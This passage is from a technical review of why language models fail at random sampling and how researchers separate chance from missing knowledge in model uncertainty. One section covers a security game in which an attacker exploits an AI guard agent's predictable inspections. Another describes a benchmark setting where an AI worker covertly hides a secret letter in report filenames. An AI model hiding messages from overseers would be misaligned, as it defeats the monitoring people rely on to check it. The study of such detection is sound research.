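Software separate from the language model, called the sampler, makes the random draw. The model first uses the prompt to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a short number. Token i then gets a probability proportional to exp(z_i/T), where z_i is its logit and T is a setting called the temperature. The sampler uses a pseudorandom number to pick one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

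Ansari (2026) points out in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that, for a fixed prompt, these steps define exactly one probability for each possible answer. The probability of answering "17" is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the probability of stopping after them. A uniform choice from 1 to 100 therefore requires the model to give each number a probability of 1%. The sampler cannot check this, because it receives the token probabilities but not the request. If the model gives 42 a probability of 78%, a flawless sampler will return 42 in about 78% of calls.

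The 78% comes from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), in which Jang, Kim and Lee sent OpenAI's GPT-4o each of several requests 200 times at a temperature of 1.

| Request | Correct frequencies | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 1% each | 42, in 78% of calls |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 10% each | 7, in 97% |
| Letter from A to Z | about 4% each | G, in 47% |
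| Coin flip | 50% each | heads, in 85% |
| A with 70% chance, B with 30% | 70% and 30% | A, in 100% |
| 1 or 5 with equal chance, never 2, 3 or 4 | 50% and 50% | 1, in 100% |

When the researchers swapped the chances of A and B, GPT-4o answered B in all 200 calls. So the instruction affected the answer, but the model gave the most probable outcome every time. That would maximize correct guesses if the task were to predict the outcome, but it is wrong for a random draw.

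### Why temperature does not repair the distribution

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, but no usable setting would produce the split in the 70/30 example. The logits of A and B differed by 14.75, so at a temperature of 1, B would come up about once in exp(14.75), or 2.5 million, calls. At 2, the highest setting that OpenAI's interface allows, it would come up about once in 1,600. A 70/30 split requires the gap divided by the temperature to equal ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which means a temperature of about 17. Temperature acts on every token in the vocabulary, so at 17 the model would mostly produce gibberish.

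Temperature also never changes which option ranks first. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. A lower temperature pushes that figure towards 100% and a higher one towards 50%, so no temperature brings it below 50%. With more than two options, a single temperature would have to correct many ratios at once.

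Arabi and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and requested probabilities. This equals the share of probability placed on the wrong outcomes. They subtracted the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. Even when they used full knowledge of the target to pick the best temperature for each of 100 distributions, the small model's error fell by only 19%.

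### Favourite numbers

Other models share the favourites that the table shows for GPT-4o. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, requested a random number 75,600 times across six models, seven languages, six temperatures and three ranges. The most common answers were 3 for the range 1 to 5 and 7 for 1 to 10. For 1 to 100, models repeatedly returned a few numbers such as 37, 47 and 73, largely regardless of temperature. Language sometimes had more effect. For 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 usually answered 3, but most often answered 1 when the prompt was in Japanese.

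Counting answers is a noisy way to measure such preferences, so Ansari calculated the probability of every number directly from the logits of 18 families of open models. On the two shorter ranges, the favourites matched those Coronado-Blázquez had found. From 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42. Instruction-tuned models almost never gave the first or last number in a range and largely avoided multiples of 10, whereas base models gave distributions closer to uniform. The sampler added little to the problem, since a common setting that discards the least probable tokens moved a median of only 3.5% more of the probability onto the wrong numbers.

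People also favour certain numbers. Ansari cites a street survey by the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka. Across that survey and three earlier studies, 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

GPT-4o chose 7 from a similar range 97% of the time, which makes it far more predictable than a model that merely copied human habits would be. Banning a model's favourite number does not make its choices random. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. They also found a favourite number in each of five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

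### Independent draws and draws with a history

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested whether results improve with larger models or other distributions. They asked Qwen3 and Gemini models for one value in each of many independent calls, then compared the values with the target distribution using standard goodness-of-fit tests. The table gives the p-values.

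| Target | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the digits 0 to 9 | 10^−235 | below 10^−300 | below 10^−300 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 10^−111 | 10^−243 | 10^−103 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 10^−104 | 10^−199 | 10^−42 |

The mismatches were not trivial, though the tiny p-values alone don't show this, because with enough draws even a trivial mismatch produces a tiny p-value. If Qwen3-32B's result on digits rests on 1,024 draws, the number Gu and colleagues used for their plots, two of its draws would match about 21% of the time, compared with 10% for a uniform source. The models again favoured numbers such as 7 and 42. Their Gaussian draws tended to cluster about half a standard deviation either side of the mean, whereas a true Gaussian peaks at the mean. Temperatures up to 10 did not produce an acceptable fit, and at the highest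 settings the models often failed to answer in the requested format.

Some preferences were for a position in the list. When asked to choose uniformly from left, right, up, down and fire, a model favoured "up". When the researchers reordered the list as up, down, left, right, fire, it favoured "left" and "right". The favourites were in or near the middle both times. Gemini models that wrote multiple-choice questions likewise tended to make C the correct answer.

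Showing Gemini 2.5 Pro all of its earlier draws brought its digits much closer to uniform, but the draws were no longer independent. Each tended to differ from the ones just before it, which made the next digit easier to guess. This pattern, called negative autocorrelation, resembles the excess switching in the coin flips of the previous section. Showing the model only its last draw was worse, because its output alternated between low digits and 7. When the model produced a long list in one reply, the values sometimes repeated every ten places.

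### A guard that an attacker can predict

Gu and colleagues show what such biases can cost in a simple security game. An agent guards four servers, A to D, and inspects one per request. An attacker who has watched the agent's habits attacks one server and succeeds unless the agent inspects it. The attacker's best choice is the server that the agent inspects least often, so the chance of success is

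1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D),

where each p is the probability that the agent inspects that server. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can be at most 1/4. The best policy is therefore to inspect each server a quarter of the time, which limits the attacker to 75%.

The prompt told the models to select each server with equal probability and explained that this would stop an attacker from exploiting them. Over 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C 70% of the time and B 30%, and almost never inspected A or D. An attacker who chose D would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. Attackers could also have succeeded 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash. Two of the models therefore did barely better than a guard that always inspected the same server, which would have allowed a 100% success rate.

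Equal frequencies alone would not make the patrol agent safe. If it inspected A, B, C and D in rotation, it would visit each server exactly a quarter of the time, but an attacker who had seen the last inspection could predict the next one and succeed every time. Draws with a history are therefore a poor fix for the agent, even where their totals look right.

### UnpredictaBench

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 448 tasks built on 40 distributions. Some tasks name the distribution, such as a Poisson with a mean of 18. Others describe a situation, such as a count of failed components, or give a short program and ask for one possible output. A few ask for a random shuffle.

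The model answers each task 100 times independently, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares its answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. The test finds the largest difference between the two sets in the share of values at or below any one point. The model passes if the p-value is at least 0.0001. KS@100 is the percentage of tasks passed, and KS@N is the same score with N answers per task.

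This test is lenient. With 100 answers, a model fails only if the largest gap exceeds about 22 percentage points, so a model simulating a fair coin would pass even if it answered heads 70 times. Software that samples from the true distribution passes every task.

| Model | 2 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 94.9% | 77.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 74.2% | 23.9% |
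| Qwen-3.5-2B | 87.0% | 58.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8% | 33.8% | 4.7% |

No model reached 40% under the standard procedure. The high scores for two answers mean little, because a model fails at that length only if both answers lie far out in the same tail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave plausible individual answers, but too few different ones. Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored below both GPT-4o and Qwen-3.5-2B, which has only about two billion parameters. GPT-4o's second place is surprising given how completely it settled on single answers in Jang and colleagues' tests, so rankings depend on the tasks.

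Nemotron exceeded the 40% ceiling when each call requested ten values instead of one, with its score rising from about 35% to 52% on the tasks used for that comparison. The test does not account for the order of the answers, so this gain does not show that the ten values were independent.

These scores come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the newest models in any of the tests are from the generation of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The scores may not carry over to later systems.

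### What reasoning changes

Reasoning could help a model work out an unfamiliar distribution more accurately. It could also help by letting the sampler's randomness send different runs down different paths. Abaskohi and colleagues found small gains when they switched reasoning on for the text and code tasks. KS@100 rose by 3.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 2.3 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for Nemotron, and did not change for Qwen3.5-35B. Qwen3.5-35B's reasoning included a much wider range of values than its answers did. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of the reasoning from nothing to 500 words and found a slight benefit for Llama 3.1 but no consistent one for two other models.

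A possible reason appears in Coronado-Blázquez's logs from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model proposed sensible procedures, such as rolling dice, running a Python function or taking the seconds from a clock, but it could not carry out any of them. In one case it made up the time 3:14:23, divided 23 by 5 and answered with the remainder, 3, which is also the most common answer for that range. In other cases it considered up to 40 candidates, settled on one and then gave a different number. Its answers were only slightly more varied than those of the best non-reasoning models.

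Jang and colleagues measured the same fault. They told GPT-4o to make up a random number u between 0 and 1, then answer A if u was below 0.70 and B otherwise. This procedure is correct if u is uniform, but GPT-4o's values of u ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the rule gave A every time. Across five target distributions, the procedure reduced the average total variation distance only from 0.52 to 0.48.

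### Supplying the randomness from outside

The same procedure works well when the random number comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a number such as 0.6394 in the prompt and asked for a uniform choice from seven colours. The model multiplied it by 7 to get 4.48, dropped the fraction, and counted along the list from zero to reach purple. For Gaussian targets, the models treated the number as a share of the distribution and looked for the value below which that share lies. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the goodness-of-fit test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed it for a Gaussian. When asked to invent its own starting number, a model favoured certain numbers, which brought the bias back.

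A longer invented seed might do better. The "string seed of thought" prompt, which *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces, tells the model to write a complex string of 16 characters and base every random decision on it. In principle, combining many weakly random characters can cancel their biases. If each character independently had a 70% chance of having an odd code number, the probability that the sum of all 16 codes was odd would be within one in a million of 50%. But a model's characters are not independent, and it also has to do the sum correctly.

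A model that can run code can call an ordinary random number generator, though Gu and colleagues found that this can also fail. Gemini models called Python's generator correctly, but the environment that ran the code appeared to start from the same seed each time, so it returned the same result. The draws became reliable only when the prompt told the model to seed the generator, for instance with the current time, and Gemini 2.5 did not always do so. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampler that keeps its state between calls, so that each call doesn't need a new seed.

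For many uses, it is simpler to have the model state the probabilities and software sample from them. When Jang and colleagues did this, the total variation distance fell to 0.03.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

Some systems let the model produce only text. For these, Xiao and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, a classical method for turning draws from an easy distribution into draws from a harder one. To produce a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, their procedure runs as follows:

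1. Software proposes 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. The prompt describes the target, the fair coin behind the proposal and the proposed value, and asks the model whether to accept it.
3. If the model accepts, the value becomes the sample. If it rejects, the procedure starts again.

The correct probability of accepting a value x is P(x)/(M·Q(x)), where P is the target distribution, Q is the proposal distribution and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If the target probability of a 1 is 0.3 and the proposals come from a fair coin, P(x)/Q(x) is 0.6 for a 1 and 1.4 for a 0, so M is 1.4. The model should always accept a 0, and accept a 1 with probability 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. Out of 100 proposals, it would accept about 50 zeros and 21 ones, so about 30% of the accepted values would be ones. Each accepted value takes M proposals on average, and M is never more than two with a fair coin.

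Xiao and colleagues tested 101 values of p from 0 to 1, drew 100 samples for each, and added up the absolute errors.

| Model | Direct request | Verbalized rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.81 | 6.08 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 21.00 | 11.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.30 | 6.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 20.27 | 5.47 |

For Llama 3.1, the average error per target fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. Even a perfect sampler would have a total of about 3.2, because 100 draws rarely match the target exactly. The method therefore removed most of the avoidable error for three of the four models.

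The results improve partly because the model has to make a random decision for only one of the two values. It should always accept the other, and models did this reliably. Errors in how often the model accepts the first value also cause smaller errors in the output. In the example with p = 0.3, a model that accepted ones 63% of the time instead of 43%, an error of 20 points, would produce 39% ones, an error of 9 points.

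The wording of the prompt also contributed, at least for Llama 3.1. When Xiao and colleagues kept the new wording but fixed the proposal at 1, which removed the outside coin, Llama's total error was 11.86, more than halfway from the direct request's result to the full method's. The same change made GPT-4.1-nano worse than a direct request, so the wording cannot explain the gain across models. Better arithmetic cannot explain it either, because Llama often left M out of its calculation, and instructions that corrected this raised its error under the full method from 6.08 to 7.36.

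The method has few practical uses. It needs a fair coin from outside the model, and a system that can provide one could usually give the model a random number to convert, or make the whole draw itself.

Retraining changes the probabilities directly. Arabi and colleagues had the small Qwen model answer each request 64 times and rewarded answers that were too rare in that group. Each answer earned 2(q − f), where q is its target probability and f is its share of the other 63 answers. This lowered the error from 0.589 to 0.376 on five families of distributions that had not appeared in training, with almost no loss on two tests of general ability. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the target.

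### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Gu and colleagues connect these failures to the knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the right policy or distribution but does not follow it. The evidence that models know the right distribution varies in strength. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the prompts stated the probabilities, so GPT-4o had to do little more than copy them to describe the distribution accurately. Its descriptions had an error of 0.03, compared with 0.43 or more for every method that asked it for one draw at a time.

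Two other experiments are harder to dismiss. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from American opinion surveys without telling it how people had answered. Its average error was 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers directly and 0.46 when it simulated respondents one by one. Xiao and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 sets of 100 zeros and ones generated in Python and asked whether each set came from a source that produces ones with a given probability. The model usually judged correctly. When it checked its own samples, it often judged that they did not match the probability it had been asked for, because they contained too many ones.

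The gap sometimes arises before execution, when a model can name a distribution but cannot work out the probabilities it implies. Arabi and colleagues' small Qwen model could name the family and parameters of most targets, but when it wrote out the probabilities of individual outcomes, they were as wrong as its draws.

Poor generation is therefore weak evidence of poor understanding. The Qwen3 models that failed to draw digits uniformly succeeded once the prompt contained a random number, so they must have been able to work out what a uniform choice required. Qwen-3.5-2B also had a better sampling score than GPT-5.4 and nearly four times the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it is unlikely to understand probability better than either.

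## Separating chance from missing knowledge

Suppose a forecaster gives each of two coins a 50% chance of landing heads. The forecaster knows for certain that the first coin is fair. The second has a fixed but unknown bias, and the forecaster considers every chance of heads from 0% to 100% equally likely. For a single flip, the two forecasts are equally good. But if each coin then lands heads 70 times in 100 flips, the forecast for the second coin should move to about 70%, while the forecast for the first should stay at 50%.

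The law of total variance expresses the difference. Let Y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let θ be the coin's chance of heads. Then

Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The first term is the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned θ, which measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the spread of the forecaster's beliefs about θ, which measures epistemic uncertainty. For the coin of unknown bias, the first term is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and the second is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. They add up to 0.25, the same total as for the fair coin.

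| What the forecaster knows | Forecast | Total variance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Nothing about the bias | 50% | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 70 heads in 100 flips | 69.6% | 0.212 | 0.210 | 0.002 |
| The coin has two heads or two tails | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

The 100 flips remove almost all of the epistemic uncertainty. They also raise the aleatoric figure from 0.167 to 0.210, although the coin has not changed. That figure is an average over the biases the forecaster still considers possible, so a forecaster who is unsure of the bias is also unsure how much of the uncertainty is due to chance.

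Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to decide immediately. It matters when the agent can gather information first. Watching some flips would help the agent predict the second coin but not the first. A language model that can search the web, run code or ask the user a question can often gather information before it answers.

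### What a second outcome reveals

Three of the four rows in the table have the same forecast, so a stated probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty a model has. Checking the model's calibration doesn't help either. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks at X-rays and reports a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. All of these scans may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bad fracture and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. In both cases half of the patients need a cast, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

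Having two doctors label each scan independently would separate chance from missing knowledge, because they would disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but on none of the clear ones.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. They train a model to predict pairs of independent responses to the same input, and let it see the first response while it predicts the second. A model that already has the right probabilities gains nothing from looking. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty about an outcome y is

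p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)].

For the coin of unknown bias, seeing one head raises the forecast probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3. The measure is therefore 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, which equals the epistemic term in the table. For the fair coin, the measure is zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that the measure equals the epistemic variance for any model whose forecasts of pairs are calibrated.

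The method needs at least two outcomes for the same input, but many inputs have only one, such as a patient who either recovers or doesn't. Two outcomes per input are enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities, but estimating their whole distribution takes many more, since the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of outcomes.

### Using a larger model as the reference

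Ordinary text rarely contains two independent continuations of the same passage. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in such text. In its example, there is little doubt about what should follow "Vänern is the largest lake in", since Vänern is a Swedish lake, so a model that is unsure lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, and no amount of training would reduce them to one.

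"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" compares a small and a large model from the same family on text that neither saw in training. It looks only at tokens where the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits, which is about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. If the large model's entropy is close to zero, the paper labels the small model's uncertainty epistemic, because a better model could remove it. If the large model is about as uncertain as the small one, the paper labels the uncertainty aleatoric. It leaves out the cases in between.

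Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues then trained probes to predict the label without access to the large model. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The table shows each probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random token of one kind above a random token of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes were trained only on Wikipedia articles, so the other columns show how well they work on different text.

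| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The small model's entropy gave an AUC of at most 0.59 on the same Wikipedia tokens. Its activations therefore contain information about which tokens a better model could predict, even among tokens on which its output looks equally uncertain. The task was easier than a practical one, though, because it left out the in-between cases. Including them lowered accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B from about 85% to about 75%.

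The labels are a bigger problem because the "aleatoric" class is a catch-all, as Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues acknowledge. An obscure date that neither model has learned gets the same label as the result of a coin flip. They tried to build a cleaner test from a database of facts, mixing questions that have one right answer with questions that have many, but could not get it to work. Probes on a small model's activations can predict when a larger model would be confident. That would help a system decide when to consult the larger model, but it is weaker evidence that either model can recognise chance.

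### The In-Context Learning Test

The same researchers also tried a method that needs neither a larger model nor any training. Like the method based on pairs, it shows the model one outcome and checks whether the forecast changes, but here the model supplies the outcome itself:

1. Take a prompt and list the model's most probable next tokens.
2. For each candidate token, build a new prompt that contains the original prompt, the candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the original prompt again.
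3. Measure the model's entropy over the next token for each new prompt, and keep the lowest value.

If the model lacks knowledge, it should treat the candidate as a hint and repeat it, which lowers the entropy. If many continuations are reasonable, the candidate should have little effect on the entropy.

The researchers first checked that a transformer can learn to behave this way. They trained a network of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions with one-bit answers. The first bit of each question showed its type. For one type, they picked the answer at random once and kept it fixed. For the other, they picked a new random answer every time the question appeared. When the prompt already contained the question with an answer, the network copied that answer for the fixed type, even if the answer was wrong. For the other type, it still gave each possible answer a probability near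 50%.

The results were much weaker on real text, which has no such bit. The test's AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA models, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the models' original entropy. In a separate comparison, removing the marker between documents lowered the AUC from 0.68 to 0.56. With Pythia models the test reached only 0.53 or 0.54, no better than the original entropy.

Even where the test works, a good forecaster who lacks knowledge would move toward a hint rather than copy it. After one head from a coin of unknown bias, the forecast for heads on the next flip should be 67%, not near certainty. All of these models also date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

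### Uncertainty along reasoning traces

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) applies the variance decomposition to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The unknown quantity is now the model's parameters w instead of a coin's bias. If p is the probability the model gives to a token or an answer, the epistemic part is the variance of p across the parameter values that the training data would support.

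Retraining a language model thousands of times to measure that variance is impractical, so it is approximated by the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to w. A large gradient means that small changes to the parameters would change p a lot, which suggests that training did not determine p precisely. The approximation assumes that the parameters are equally uncertain in every direction. The aleatoric part is estimated using p(1 − p) and the entropy of the model's next-token distribution.

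They calculated these measures at each step for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and summarised each trace by features such as its average early uncertainty and how steeply the uncertainty fell. A simple classifier used these features to predict whether the final answer was correct. On school mathematics problems its AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, and for one model the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. On logic puzzles its AUC ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.80.

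Traces that led to wrong answers had higher aleatoric uncertainty than traces that led to correct ones, but lower epistemic uncertainty about the answer itself. Grünefeld and colleagues take this to mean that wrong answers tend to be close to what the model saw in training. A model can be wrong even when its parameters are settled, so low epistemic uncertainty on this measure does not guarantee that it knows the answer.

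The result also raises doubts about the aleatoric label. Every problem in these tests has one correct answer that follows from the question, so the answer doesn't depend on chance. Some of the entropy reflects a free choice of wording, but much of it must come from the model's difficulty with the problem.

For example, at fixed parameters, a 50% forecast gives p(1 − p) = 0.25 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias. The gradient may not separate the coins either, because a model can learn to forecast 50% for the coin of unknown bias so thoroughly that its parameters are as settled as they are for the fair coin. The remaining uncertainty is about the coin, and the way to reveal it is to show the model some flips.

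### Disputes over the distinction

Some researchers think the distinction itself is flawed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that published definitions contradict one another even in simple cases. One case amounts to the last row of the first table, a coin with either two heads or two tails. Epistemic uncertainty about this coin is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, because one predicts heads with certainty and the other tails. It is close to its minimum if it means the number of remaining hypotheses, because only two are left. Both descriptions are accurate. The first definition measures how much the missing fact matters to the forecast, and the second measures how much is left to find out, which is little because a single flip would settle it.

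Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. If a forecaster fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Under some definitions this error is aleatoric, because no straight line can remove it, while under others it is epistemic, because a curve could. The same problem arises with pseudorandom sequences, which only some networks can learn to predict, and with a coin toss, which only an observer who knew its full physical state could predict.

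Kirchhof and colleagues also object on empirical grounds, citing a comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which many methods produced separate aleatoric and epistemic scores. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they often measured the same thing. That is a serious fault in the methods, but it doesn't show that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are the same.

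Loose use of "epistemic" and "aleatoric" adds to the confusion between missing knowledge and chance. In the grading prompt of *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a wrong answer counts as "epistemic" if the model stated it confidently and "aleatoric" if the model hedged. But the questions are factual, so the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge in both cases.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different ideas. They propose starting from a specific decision and its possible losses. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises their definition of uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from the best decision it can make given its beliefs. The epistemic part is how much that loss should fall after the agent collects more data in a specified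 way.

### Fixing the observer and the budget

This proposal replaces the usual definitions but also suggests how to keep the distinction. The coin toss is a counterexample only if we don't specify who is observing the coin and what they may do. The table shows how often a forecaster who bets on the more likely side should expect to lose. The figures for the second coin are averages over all its possible biases.

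| What the forecaster can do before betting | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| See 1 flip | 50% | 33.3% |
| See 10 flips | 50% | 27.3% |
| See 100 flips | 50% | 25.2% |
| See any number of flips | 50% | 25.0% |
| Measure the physics of each toss perfectly | 0% | 0% |

Within any row, the split between reducible and irreducible error is clear. A forecaster who can see 10 flips of the second coin can expect to remove 22.7 percentage points of error, and the other 27.3 are irreducible on that budget. The split is different for both coins in the last row because that row describes a different observer. A budget can also limit computing time, as in the definition of epiplexity.

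*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to test language models. Each case has a complete description that determines the outcome, but the model reads only a memo that reveals part of it. The researchers know how often each complete description occurs, so they can calculate the exact probability of the outcome given the memo. Hiding more of the description raises the irreducible error without changing the cases.

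In one of their three simulated settings, an AI worker files reports under names that include 16 random letters. Half the time, the worker also hides a secret letter at a fixed position in the name. The memo narrows the secret down to m possible letters and asks whether the worker hid it. Suppose one of those m letters appears at the right position. The worker would put that particular letter there with probability 1/m, and chance alone would do so with probability 1/26, so the probability that the worker hid the secret is

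(1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26/(26 + m).

This is 96% if the memo gives the exact letter, 87% if it gives a range of four, and 76% if it gives a range of eight. Across all cases, the lowest possible error rates are 1.9%, 7.4% and 14.5%. The memo doesn't identify which position matters, but a model could learn this from labelled examples. Learning it would fill a gap in the model's knowledge but would not remove the irreducible error.

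Dai and colleagues score a model by subtracting the penalty for the exact probabilities from the model's expected logarithmic penalty, which leaves only the avoidable part of the penalty. They compared 16 models, each with 25 labelled examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the exact probabilities in two settings, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest in the third, where the task was to predict whether a conference would accept a paper.

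More examples did not always help. In the paper-acceptance setting, GPT-5.6 Luna's avoidable penalty rose from 0.29 bits per case with no examples to 0.59 bits with 50. A forecast of 90% heads for a fair coin has an avoidable penalty of 0.74 bits. The examples contain information about the rule, but each outcome is partly due to chance. Fitting those outcomes too closely would produce this increase, although Dai and colleagues do not establish the cause. For Jev, a model designed to output probabilities for decisions, the penalty fell from 0.36 to 0.29 bits.

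ProbabilityBench shows that testers can exactly separate chance from missing knowledge if they fix the information the model receives. It doesn't test whether the model can make that separation itself. Such a test would need to have the model predict how much its forecast would change with more information, and then check that prediction.

### Ambiguous wording

A user may also ask whether "the coin" will land heads when a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin are both on the table. The best forecast is again 50%, but the uncertainty comes from the ambiguous question rather than from chance or ignorance about coins. The model can resolve it by asking the user which coin they mean.

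Many researchers nevertheless count ambiguity as aleatoric. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reason that even a perfect model could not answer "What is the capital of this country?" without more context. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, measure uncertainty from ambiguity by generating several clarified versions of a question and checking how much the model's answers differ between them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this approach contradicts itself, because it labels the uncertainty irreducible and then recommends asking the user a question that would reduce it. They define ambiguity as epistemic whenever the user is available to answer, and as irreducible only when nobody can be asked, for instance when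 a model processes old documents.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid the argument by treating ambiguity as a separate source of uncertainty. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has a single right answer, the second has several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third is too vague to answer. They then tested 16 ways of scoring a model's uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1. A method gets a 1 if discarding the answers it scores as most uncertain removes errors as efficiently as possible, and a 0 if it does no better than discarding answers at random.

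On single-answer questions alone, the 16 methods scored between 0.45 and 0.64. All of them scored lower on questions with several right answers, and also when vague questions were added to the single-answer ones. Asking the model to state its confidence had the largest drop from multiple right answers, from 0.61 to 0.26. A model that knows several right answers may split its probability between them, and many methods count that split as uncertainty. Vague questions caused the opposite error, because models showed too little uncertainty when answering them.

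In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) measure a question's ambiguity by having a model list possible readings, merging those that mean the same thing, and calculating the entropy over the remaining readings. "When did the series The Office end?" has at least a British and an American reading. If those were the only two and equally likely, the entropy would be 1 bit. They argue that comparing answers is the wrong way to find ambiguity, because a model that knows little about a subject may give the same guess under every reading, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two paraphrases of one reading differently, which looks like ambiguity but isn't.

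Skipping the answers cut the amount of generated text by a factor of 4 to 26 and slightly improved the detection of ambiguous questions, from an AUC of 0.61 to 0.63. Both AUCs are closer to guessing (0.5) than to reliable detection, so a system using either method would often ask for clarification about clear questions and fail to ask about ambiguous ones.

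## Acting under noise: declining a forecast and repeating a measurement

A system acting on an uncertain forecast can answer, gather more information or decline. The best choice depends partly on whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge, since a web search can find the date of a battle but not next month's share price. Someone running noisy experiments faces a related choice between measuring the same sample again and measuring a new one. Repeating a measurement can show how much of the first reading was due to chance, but it leaves one fewer measurement for new samples.

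### Unpredictable and unanswerable questions

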